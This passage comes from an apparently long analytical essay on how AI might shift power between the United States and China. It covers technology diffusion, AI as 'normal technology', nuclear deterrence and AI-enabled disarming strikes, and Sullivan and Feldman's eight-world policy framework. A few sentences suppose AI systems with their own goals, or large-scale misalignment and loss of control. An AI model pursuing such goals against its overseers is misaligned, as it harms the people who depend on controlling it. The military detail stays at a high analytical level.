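Horowitz restated the practical lesson in *What America Gets Wrong About the AI Race*, a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article with Radha Iyengar Plumb. Both had worked on AI at the Pentagon under President Biden. They argued that to win, a country must deploy the best technology as well as develop it. Similarly, Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five AI races between the United States and China, only one of which is about innovation. Two others are about adopting AI in national security organizations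 and in the economy. This is a weaker claim than Ding's, because it treats adoption as important alongside invention but doesn't rank it higher.

### Why cheap prediction makes judgment scarcer

Armies also face a difficulty that money and reorganization may not remove. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) treats machine learning as a way to make statistical prediction cheaper. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment (deciding what to value and how much) and action. When one input to a product becomes cheaper, the inputs used alongside it become more valuable, so cheaper prediction raises the value of good data and clear judgment.

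Suppose a system estimates a 90 percent chance that a truck is a missile launcher and a 10 percent chance that it is an ambulance. A commander who thinks hitting an ambulance is five times as bad as letting a launcher escape would fire, because the expected harm (0.1 × 5 = 0.5) is less than the expected benefit (0.9 × 1 = 0.9). Given the same prediction, one who thinks it is twenty times as bad would hold fire, because the expected harm is then 2. A better sensor might settle this case by raising the 90 percent to 99.9, but it could not determine how either commander should weigh the two mistakes.

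Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work best where data are good and the goal is clear, as in much of logistics and administration. Commanders may automate too early when the goal is clear but the data are poor. People and machines have to work together when the data are good but the goal is in dispute, and people must decide when the data are poor and the goal is unclear. Much of war is of this last kind, since enemies hide, deceive and change their methods. An enemy also has more reason to corrupt data or confuse commanders once an army depends on AI. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect military organizations that adopt AI to become more complex, and they expect friction and controversy rather than the quick robotic wars and decisive shifts in power that others predict.

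Their article predates AI agents that carry out long tasks, so "prediction" now sounds too narrow. Such agents might also learn to predict a commander's judgments, which seems feasible for decisions that officers make thousands of times. Predicting the decision to start a war or risk a nuclear exchange is much harder, because there are few past cases and leaders may not know what they want until they face the choice.

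### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the fullest argument for slow impact in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to transformative technologies such as electricity or the internet. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, and they cite Ding on how countries differ in spreading technology. They exclude military AI, a large omission for a question about power among states, because it involves secret capabilities and dynamics of its own.

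They make separate claims about invention, application and adoption.

*Invention* means new AI methods that improve what models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that invention will be slower than enthusiasts think, partly because AI researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others, as they neglected neural networks for decades. But they write that their main conclusion would hold even if progress in methods sped up without limit. Neither a model that proves a famous theorem nor a disappointing new model is therefore evidence for or against that conclusion.

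*Application* means turning methods into products that work, a step they call innovation. Reliability is the main obstacle. A tool for predicting sepsis in hospital patients did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in actual hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors' own diagnoses. Development is also limited by how quickly developers can gain real-world experience. The program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess within hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of learning required real roads and an acceptable risk of crashes.

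*Adoption* begins when people or firms decide to use a product, and wide diffusion may also require changes to organizations, laws and habits. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI. Because most of them used it rarely, it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same delay in the history of electricity, where productivity gains remained hard to find for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station.

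Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will do meaningfully better than people who use AI, except in tasks such as chess where speed is decisive. Readers can reject this claim and still accept the rest of the essay. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events. If they are right, chance would limit both sides' forecasts, and better AI would not let a state foresee its rivals' choices much more accurately than those rivals' own analysts could.

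### Can AI do the work of adopting AI?

The most obvious weakness in the historical comparison is that a sufficiently capable AI, unlike electricity, might be able to redesign a factory. It could write the software that connects it to a firm's old systems, clean up the firm's data, train the staff and draft new procedures. It might also supply the engineering skill that Ding's theory depends on, in which case a country with few engineers could pay for AI that does the work of many.

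The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) develops part of this reply. It argues that AI is easy to fit into existing work because people can deal with it much as a lawyer deals with a paralegal, and that individuals can start using it without waiting for institutional approval. It cites one study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. It also predicts that the boldest adopters will set the pace, even if some hospitals are cautious.

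Narayanan and Kapoor answered the argument about rapid adoption in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) by distinguishing deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new model overnight, but diffusion depends on how much they use it and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users were using them on a given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. The 12 percent is hard to reconcile with the figure of 76 percent, and the gap shows why Ding distrusts such surveys.

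The two sides disagree partly about whose adoption matters. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the most important users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. A few thousand employees at an AI company, who know the technology well and face little regulation, can adopt each new model immediately. If that is enough to start an intelligence explosion, slow adoption in other professions, such as dentistry, hardly matters. Ding holds that a small group of brilliant users does not make a country powerful. His theory would fail if a few adopters were enough for military or economic dominance.

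Software development offers the best test so far, because AI is very good at it and few rules restrict its use there. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes research on 100,000 developers who used the code-sharing site GitHub. AI agents increased the amount of code these developers wrote eightfold, but the amount of software they released by only 30 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI has mostly sped up the writing of code, and that people still have to decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility for it.

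Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time on coding. If coding takes a quarter of the time and becomes eight times as fast, total output rises by 28 percent. If it becomes instantaneous, output still rises by only a third. Lines of code are a crude measure of work, so the close match with the observed 30 percent may be partly luck. Still, the arithmetic shows how a huge improvement in one task can have a small effect on total output.

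It is less certain that people will keep doing the remaining tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor say that better models alone will not automate them, and they give two reasons for keeping people in charge of the final product. The first is that today's AI is too unreliable, but better models could fix that. The second is that societies can choose, through law and custom, to hold people accountable. Hospitals and banks may well make that choice. But in the military case, which Narayanan and Kapoor left out, a government that fears defeat has a strong incentive to waive accountability rules for its army or its AI companies.

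In a footnote to the 2025 guide, they also concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Their main view, though, is that self-improvement would not remove obstacles outside the AI system, such as regulation or the need to experiment on people. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their essay, suggests that an AI might get around some of these obstacles if becoming superhuman at coding gave it general skills that let it advance in other fields with little feedback from use. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that AI companies are already adopting their own products productively, but it is not evidence about the rest of the economy.

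How much the lag shrinks depends on how much of the work AI cannot speed up. If the lag would otherwise be forty years, as it was for electricity, and AI makes some of the work of adoption ten times as fast, the lag falls to 22 years when AI speeds up half of the work and to less than eight when it speeds up 90 percent. Wiring a building and passing a law are among the tasks that AI cannot speed up today, and the AI Futures Project agrees that factories and robots face more barriers than offices do.

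A shorter lag would not necessarily make differences between countries less important. Imagine one country would need 20 years to adopt AI fully and another would need 30. If AI made every part of adoption ten times as fast in both, they would need two years and three, and the better adopter's advantage would shrink from ten years to one. A lead at the frontier could easily outweigh that one year. But suppose the slower country's extra ten years come from officials who block change or from a power grid that takes a decade to expand, and AI can't speed up either. The first country would then need two years and the second twelve, so the advantage would still be ten years.

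## The view that nuclear weapons limit what AI can change

A country could lead the world in both inventing and adopting AI and still be unable to conquer a much weaker opponent that has nuclear weapons. Fearon argues this in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, reached a similar conclusion in "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", a 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*. They explained their reasoning at length in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast and gave more weight there than Fearon does to the speed of AI progress.

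### Second-strike capability and the nuclear revolution

*Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. It depends less on how many warheads a country owns than on how many would survive and whether anyone could still order their use. The United States keeps its weapons in silos, on submarines and on bombers, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which can be hidden under bridges or in tunnels. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed just one could lose its largest cities.

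Thomas Schelling, Robert Jervis and others developed the theory of the *nuclear revolution* to explain what nuclear weapons changed. A country once had to defeat its enemy's armed forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but a nuclear-armed state can destroy those cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. Fearon points out that a state like North Korea would once have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. With nuclear weapons, it can deter an invasion by itself.

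The theory does not predict peace. Fearon compares conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the prize has an advantage. Winter-Levy estimates that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on the issues that matter most to Moscow. If AI made the American economy 150 times as large as Russia's, Russia could still respond by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

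Much of the evidence for the theory consists of wars that did not happen. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, notes that Vladimir Putin has not attacked any country under American nuclear protection during the war in Ukraine. This fits the theory, although Russia may also have had no forces to spare. In May 2025, India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, and the fighting lasted only days. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) calls it a rare conventional conflict between nuclear powers. The record is stronger evidence that nuclear weapons prevent conquest than that they prevent smaller attacks.

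### Why Fearon doubts a disarming strike

A state could escape this condition by destroying nearly all of an opponent's nuclear weapons before launch or stopping nearly all of them in flight. Fearon considers both unlikely, even with superintelligence.

In a disarming strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, trucks, bombers and buried stores of weapons, and destroy them all at about the same time. AI could analyze the data, but sensors, missiles and communications would still have to function across thousands of steps. The table shows the chance of destroying every target if each attack succeeds or fails independently.

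| Chance of destroying each target | All of 10 targets | All of 100 targets | All of 300 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

Real failures would be correlated, so the attacker's odds could be much better or much worse than these. A breakthrough in sensing might expose every submarine at once, or a decoy that fooled the AI once might fool it everywhere.

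The attacker also could not know which row of the table applied. Fearon is doubtful mainly because nobody can test such an operation. It would take about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below one in a thousand. A navy can practice following an opponent's submarines for years, but it cannot rehearse destroying them together with everything else. Simulations can help, and Fearon thinks AI might improve them, but he doubts that anyone could tell whether the new forecasts were more accurate or highly misleading. Lalwani imagines a president who would have to risk the country on advisers' claim that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

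Opponents would also make the search harder. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon draws on, argues that combining data from many sensors to find every weapon may be computationally intractable, even for quantum computers, and that decoys can make the problem as hard as the defender wants. AI could help design the deception and so might serve as a "fog of war machine," a phrase Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes in describing his view. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go as far as Geist. Proofs of intractability usually concern the hardest version of a problem, so they do not rule out an approximate answer that is good enough against a particular fleet.

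An attacker might instead use AI to hack the opponent's command network. Fearon replies that this would disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government. States can also disconnect more of their nuclear systems from outside networks and authenticate orders with printed tables of random codes.

### Why a missile shield would not be enough

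Missile defenses have less than 30 minutes to detect, track and destroy warheads that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. An attacker can add decoys, which are often much cheaper than interceptors, or use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

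Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worries about American missile defense. Fearon also suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into an opponent's cities in advance, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes.

Someone could reply that a superintelligence would find the smuggled bombs too, but Fearon thinks a debate cannot guide policy if it allows AI any ability that physics permits. AI that powerful would also undermine the case for racing, since nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. Fearon admits that his argument would fail in one case, if AI gave one side highly effective mind control before the other had it.

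### The dangers Fearon considers greater

Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups than about a great power with superintelligence. If AI let anyone design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, he thinks it obvious that more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. States have reasons not to release one, because they fear retaliation and may be unable to protect their own populations from the disease. A terrorist group may not care about either. Such groups have also struggled to make and spread biological agents on a large scale, but a pathogen that spread by itself would remove much of that difficulty.

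His other concern is *mass subversion*, in which individuals, groups or governments use AI to spread distrust and weaken a society's ability to act together. Social media already does some of this. Fearon expects AI to cause more division and skepticism, which would also make it harder for a society to put AI to good use. He thinks it fanciful that AI could persuade a huge majority to believe whatever its owner wanted.

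The United States and China might cooperate against terrorist use of AI, much as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But governments would find biological research much harder to monitor than nuclear programs, and the benefits of that research give them a strong reason to keep it widely accessible. Fearon takes no position on whether AI systems might themselves become a threat. This gap is important because deterrence works by threatening what an opponent values, and an AI with its own goals might not value the cities that nuclear weapons threaten.

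### How AI might weaken deterrence

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then build several huge systems at once, while a country without comparable AI struggled to pay for countermeasures.

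He proposes finding submarines with satellites, some using radar to detect wakes and others using lasers to detect the submarines themselves at depths of up to about 200 meters in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow them. The radar satellites could also track mobile launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop the missiles that survived the first strike. Very accurate, low-yield warheads might keep deaths in the tens of thousands instead of the millions, which could weaken leaders' moral reluctance to strike.

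AI may also find targets by learning their habits. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, compares this to American car insurers' phone apps, which can tell from driving style whether a parent or a teenager is at the wheel. A military could combine satellite images, intercepted signals and other data to learn how missile crews move. It might not need an exact location. In most public models of an attack on these missiles, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so an AI that shrank the area to a tenth would let the attacker use about a tenth as many warheads.

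Pimpale's argument depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares the price of an additional weapon with the price of neutralizing it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, until AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000. That is a hundredfold reduction, but he predicts a tenfold one, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. The other side could still add cheap decoys.

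His evidence on costs also doesn't fully support a tenfold reduction. At two rocket companies, research, development and administration account for roughly 49 to 69 percent of spending, so eliminating all of that spending would make their products only two to three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, more than two-thirds of the remaining costs would have to disappear too. Pimpale expects some of these to fall because component prices include a lot of engineering work. For example, a device that lets a satellite measure its orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. A tenfold reduction is possible, but only if AI transforms production as well as design.

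A first strike and missile defenses could be effective together even if neither was perfect. China has about 620 nuclear warheads, according to an estimate cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. If a first strike destroyed 90 percent of them and missile defenses stopped 80 percent of the rest, about 12 would reach their targets. If the strike destroyed 99 percent and the defenses stopped 85 percent, fewer than one would get through on average, but there would still be about a 60 percent chance that at least one did.

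Experts disagree about whether such improvements matter. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think an attacker gains nothing meaningful by reducing retaliation from hundreds of warheads to dozens, since dozens would still be devastating. The US government has long favored *damage limitation*, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A state that could limit the damage might also make more credible threats, even if it never attacked. AI cannot settle this disagreement because it rests on a political judgment about how much loss a leader would accept.

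Winter-Levy thinks AI is most likely to weaken deterrence through cyberattacks on command systems, though he considers this area especially uncertain. Even an attack that only delayed retaliation might give other forces time to find submarines and mobile launchers. The American nuclear command network has more than 150 component systems, and some may have weaknesses that AI could discover. But some command bunkers are about 700 meters underground, and British submarines carry a sealed letter that may instruct the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the government. An attacker also could not test its malware on the real network without appearing to start a nuclear war.

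### Whether defenders could adapt in time

The speed of AI progress matters because countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the attacker is faster, the defender's weapons are unusually vulnerable for a time. The US Navy had a limited advantage of this kind between the 1960s and the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, so the Navy became quite good at tracking them, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

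The problem could become much larger if undersea sensing made a century's worth of progress by 2040, as Pruet and colleagues imagine. The science would then be about fifty years ahead of where it was once expected to be when the last Columbia-class submarine is due to retire. They suggest this could begin, for example, with AI helping to discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make extremely sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. As of February 2026, nobody had confirmed such a discovery.

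However, faster research would not produce a fleet of detectors at the same speed, because the attacker would have to build them and deploy them across a vast ocean, partly in waters where opponents could sabotage them. Defenders could also protect their existing submarines by jamming sensors, playing recordings of submarines through underwater speakers, or keeping the submarines close to home. Fearon credits a colleague, Andrew Lim, with suggesting that the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

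Suppose an attacker needed ten years to build a visible network of sensors, and the defender needed five to develop countermeasures once construction began. The defender would be ready first. But if the attacker needed only one year to adapt AI software to data it already collected, the defender would be vulnerable for four years, or longer if it failed to notice. Winter-Levy considers hidden improvements like this particularly dangerous. Testing the software, persuading a president to trust it and changing military plans would still slow the attacker.

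Technical studies mostly support Fearon in the near term. Eli Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, published in *International Security*. He found that only using AI to process passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise, offered a real improvement, and an incremental one. He concluded that none of these technologies posed a meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are currently hard to find. Tom Stefanick, whose study Winter-Levy recommends, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) also concludes that physics keeps the seas far from transparent for now. Asia Times, by contrast, carried a forecast that sensors may expose submarines by the 2030s much as radar exposed aircraft in the last century. The technical studies are better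 evidence about known methods than about what science might produce if it advanced ten times as fast.

The country with the best AI might not be the first to field better undersea equipment. Horowitz told a US commission that China could easily take the lead in fielding new undersea capabilities over 10 to 15 years, because it has fewer industrial constraints and accepts more risk from imperfect systems (*Mike Horowitz Testimony*, 2026). According to Brookes, China is combining air, surface and underwater sensors into a single anti-submarine system (*RADM Brookes Testimony*, 2026). Such a system could also protect China's own missile submarines by driving hostile ones away.

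China is already making its nuclear forces harder to destroy. Stanciuc describes a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers worried that American AI could find and destroy China's missiles faster. China has built about 320 silos and tested a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026, and forecasters widely expect its arsenal to reach about 1,000 warheads by 2030. The silos were under construction by 2021, so recent advances in AI cannot explain the whole buildup. But the buildup shows that a nuclear power can respond to a threat before an opponent can carry it out. Some responses carry their own risks. Missile trucks that drive faster are harder to hit but more likely to crash, and officers authorized to launch without central approval might do so by mistake.

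### What nuclear weapons would not prevent

Fearon's argument is mainly about conquest. A nuclear arsenal can protect a country's territory without protecting its share of the world economy. If one country outgrew the rest of the world, as Tom Davidson thinks possible, it could dominate markets and claim resources in space without invading anyone. Rivals could hardly credibly threaten nuclear war over each lost contract or solar farm.

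A leading state might also get its way through pressure too weak to provoke nuclear retaliation. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could create new ways to apply such pressure, but notes that sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda have a poor record of forcing nuclear-armed states to give up anything they care deeply about. They are more likely to work on lesser issues. Fearon thinks the first countries to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A patient state could also take many steps, each too small to justify a nuclear war.

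Still, Fearon expects AI to favor defenders on the conventional battlefield once several states have it, because attacking troops have to cross open ground and expose themselves to fire. He also thinks widespread hacking might discourage attacks, since commanders would not know whether their own systems would work. The effect would be very different if only one side could find and remove intrusions from its own systems and also disable its opponent's systems.

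Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so the limit on conquest is weakest for most countries. The others depend on conventional defenses, or on an ally's promise to risk its own cities for them. In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced plans to expand France's arsenal and use it to strengthen the security of other European states, according to Perry World House. A large lead in AI could therefore be decisive against most of the world even if it left Russia, China and North Korea safe from invasion. Such a lead would also give countries without nuclear weapons a stronger reason to acquire them, and Fearon thinks AI might make acquiring them easier.

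## Frameworks that plan for several possible futures

Each of these views is most persuasive if AI develops in a particular way. A small lead is most likely to be decisive if progress accelerates toward superintelligence. Wide adoption matters more if progress slows or rivals can easily copy the most advanced systems, and nuclear deterrence is safest if defenders have years to adapt. Segal notes that many leaders of AI companies expect present trends to continue, which could bring superintelligence within three to five years. Other researchers are more skeptical, and Segal thinks it is hard to estimate how and when new capabilities will emerge.

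Sullivan and Feldman, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, conclude that the US government should prepare for several futures, defined by the few unknowns that would change policy most, rather than rely on one forecast. People who want to put most resources into the frontier assume that breakthroughs build on one another and are hard to copy, while those who would rather spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. Sullivan and Feldman want officials to state such assumptions openly.

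Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) provide some evidence in *Infinite Potential* that hidden assumptions matter this much. They ran exercises for RAND in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of "AGI." The advice depended on how much time participants thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first recommended a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

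### Three questions and eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman ask whether AI will accelerate toward superintelligence or plateau for an extended period. They call AI in the second case "bounded and jagged." It is bounded because progress reaches limits, and jagged because a system might excel at mathematics or coding but struggle with judgment or physical work.

They also cover how hard it is to catch up. Catching up would be easy if a rival could steal a model's weights, train good models on older chips or use *distillation* (training a less capable model to imitate a more advanced one). It would be hard if the frontier depended on chips, data, infrastructure and experienced people, which a rival cannot copy along with the software.

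The third question is whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on adopting and exporting existing technology while it copies American advances. China gets a separate question because it is the main American competitor at the frontier. Each of the three questions has two possible answers, which gives eight worlds.

| World | Course of AI | Catch-up | Is China racing? | Main task for the United States |
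|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Yes | Reach and secure the frontier first without losing control of AI |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | No | Manage a dominant position and reassure other countries |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Yes | Withstand AI-enabled threats while staying at the frontier |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | No | Decide how to use a brief lead |
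| Five | Bounded | Hard | Yes | Sustain a long innovation race and spread American systems early |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | No | Entrench a comfortable lead and make AI safe |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems faster than China spreads its own |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the global default |

World One is close to the future Aschenbrenner describes. In it, the United States might have to mobilize industry on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and choose between a single secure project and several competing laboratories. In World Two, the United States would have enough of a lead to slow down by itself until safety work caught up. In World Three, a single national project would do little for security, because rivals would quickly copy whatever it built.

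In World Eight, AI would resemble many past technologies, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But Sullivan and Feldman's prescription for that world differs from Ding's. They mostly use "diffusion" to mean getting other countries to use American AI, while Ding cares about how widely a country uses AI in its own economy. The United States could supply most of the world's AI and still use it badly at home.

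Sullivan has not committed to one world. In the television interview *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (Amanpour and Company, 2026), he said the heads of major American AI companies believe they are living in World One. In that world, he expected the winner to take "a heck of a lot," though not quite everything. But he called easy catch-up "totally credible," because Chinese companies were using distillation to follow American models closely. In October he estimated the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

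### One policy in several worlds

In World One, for example, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten restrictions on selling advanced chips to China as far as the government could enforce them. The restrictions would cover every layer of the semiconductor supply chain, and the government would coordinate with allies so that China could not buy the same goods elsewhere.

In World Three, the value of the restrictions would depend on why catching up was easy. If China had developed a good alternative to American chips, the restrictions would be almost useless. If it was relying on distillation, theft or the spread of new algorithms, they could still slow China down, because a copied model needs chips to run.

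In World Five, restrictions would slow China's advance, but badly designed ones could also hinder the spread of American systems abroad. In World Seven, restrictions would help less and in extreme cases might do harm, because China could replicate American technology while the restrictions hindered American exports.

These answers differ mainly because catch-up is hard in Worlds One and Five and easy in Three and Seven. Enforcement matters too. Sullivan said at Harvard that China produces about 4 percent as many chips as the American company Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access to foreign data centers bring its effective share closer to 40 percent. If both figures use the same measure, about nine-tenths of the computing power available to China comes from those two routes. In that case, closing them would achieve more than a stricter limit on direct sales.

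Sullivan and Feldman would have officials test each policy first against whichever of the eight worlds they consider most likely, then against the most dangerous worlds, even if these seem unlikely. Officials would also ask whether they could reverse the policy later.

Suppose officials think World Seven has a 60 percent chance and World One a 10 percent chance, and that restrictions make no difference in the others. If restrictions reduce national advantage by one unit in World Seven but increase it by 20 in World One, the expected gain is 0.1 × 20 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units, so they are worth having even though they do harm in the most likely world. If the gain in World One is only 5 units, the expected result is −0.1 units, and they are not worth having. Two officials could therefore agree about the odds and still disagree about the policy. They could use the framework to see that they disagreed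 about the stakes, but not to work out who was right.

Reversibility doesn't settle whether to restrict chip sales either. A government can lift a ban but cannot recall chips a rival has already bought. But if a ban leads China to build a competitive chip industry, lifting the ban will not make that industry disappear. Sullivan himself favors restrictions. He told Amanpour and Company that computing power was the most important ingredient in AI, and he criticized the Trump administration's decision to let China buy some advanced chips.

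An agreement with China to slow development would also be worth more in some worlds than in others. In World One, both sides would have reason to fear losing control of superintelligence, but each could gain enormously by cheating. A deal might be more viable in World Three, because both governments would also fear that terrorists or rogue states could copy the technology. Sullivan said in October that China was not ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier," though he expected the two countries to negotiate eventually. It took nearly a year to negotiate even the simple understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

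### From capability to power

Sullivan and Feldman's questions cover how capable AI becomes and who has it, but leave open exactly how a country would turn that capability into power. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where he works, focuses on this step, called conversion. Stokes assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, but argues that building it would not automatically make either the United States or China dominant. A country would also have to apply it to specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail to do so.

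Stokes proposes five mechanisms by which AGI could change the balance of power:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- downstream political effects

A country could gain power through some of these and lose it through others. If AGI made an economy grow faster but put many people out of work, for example, political unrest could cancel part of the gain. Stokes recommends programs to cushion the effects on society, at home and abroad.

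He also divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it while the other does not, and both have it. Policies that suit one phase may make no sense in another. For example, CNAS recommends that the US government rehearse how and when it might act to keep China from building AGI, which it would have to do while China was still pursuing it. CNAS also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first.

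The length of the third phase, when only one country has AGI, could determine which mechanisms matter. If it lasts six months, the leader could use AGI for cyberattacks, propaganda and software, but a factory that takes four years to build would open long after the other country had AGI. If it lasts ten years, the leader could rebuild whole industries before the other country gets AGI. The argument that the lead would be decisive is therefore stronger if AGI produces much better weapons quickly, or if the first country uses this phase to stop the second from catching up.

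Stokes acknowledges that the phases could blur together if AGI emerges gradually or nobody outside can observe it. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable." A government could hardly carry out its plan for a rival getting AGI if it could not tell when that had happened. Stokes therefore recommends better ways to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems.

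Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI also ask how AI changes power, but they focus on technical facts that AI companies could help establish. They interviewed former officials, generals and leaders of nuclear weapons laboratories, none of whom felt confident predicting the future. From these interviews and earlier research, they identify three ways AI could change power. It could affect states' ability to project force and deter attack, the resources that national power requires, or states' ability to understand their rivals.

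For force and deterrence, the main uncertainty they examine is how much AI will speed up militarily important science. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, who hopes to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote Kapoor and Narayanan, who warn that AI might slow science down by making good predictions from incorrect theories, so that researchers keep those theories for longer. Current defense plans assume that science will advance at its historical rate, so those plans would be inadequate if Microsoft's chief executive turned out to be right.

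On resources, they ask whether a country with ten times as much AI computing power as its adversary would make discoveries decisively faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumptions suggest that ten times as many AI researchers would work only about 5.6 times as fast, because they would duplicate some of one another's efforts. If the two countries had equivalent laboratories and equipment, the advantage would fall to a little over three times. Whether that advantage is decisive depends on how long it lasts and what there is to discover.

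The geopolitical impact also depends on the total computing power that militarily important AI requires. If it needs far more than companies have used so far, only the United States and perhaps China could build it, and other countries would risk becoming militarily irrelevant. If it needs very little, small groups could develop dangerous weapons.

Pruet and colleagues propose two measures that governments could track. *National Inference Compute* is the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. *Compute Mobilization Latency* is the time it would take to redirect computing power to a national purpose. Even if a country had ten times as many chips as its adversary, they would contribute little in a three-week crisis if redirecting them took two months.

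To understand their rivals, states need to know how long secrets will last. Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what ministers said about a war plan, from technological secrets, facts about the world that a clever enough person or machine could rediscover. Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography, a method now basic to secure communication, and kept it secret for years before other researchers published it. An AI might find something comparable without any spying. If it worked inside a small data center, other countries might see no sign of the discovery. AI could therefore both expose old secrets and create new ones.

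### How many actors control the frontier

The consequences also depend on whether one country makes these discoveries or many do. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, treat this as the key factor. They developed eight scenarios for RAND, tested them in 26 interviews and revised them. They looked for extreme outcomes instead of the most likely ones, arguing that governments should prepare for unlikely disasters too.

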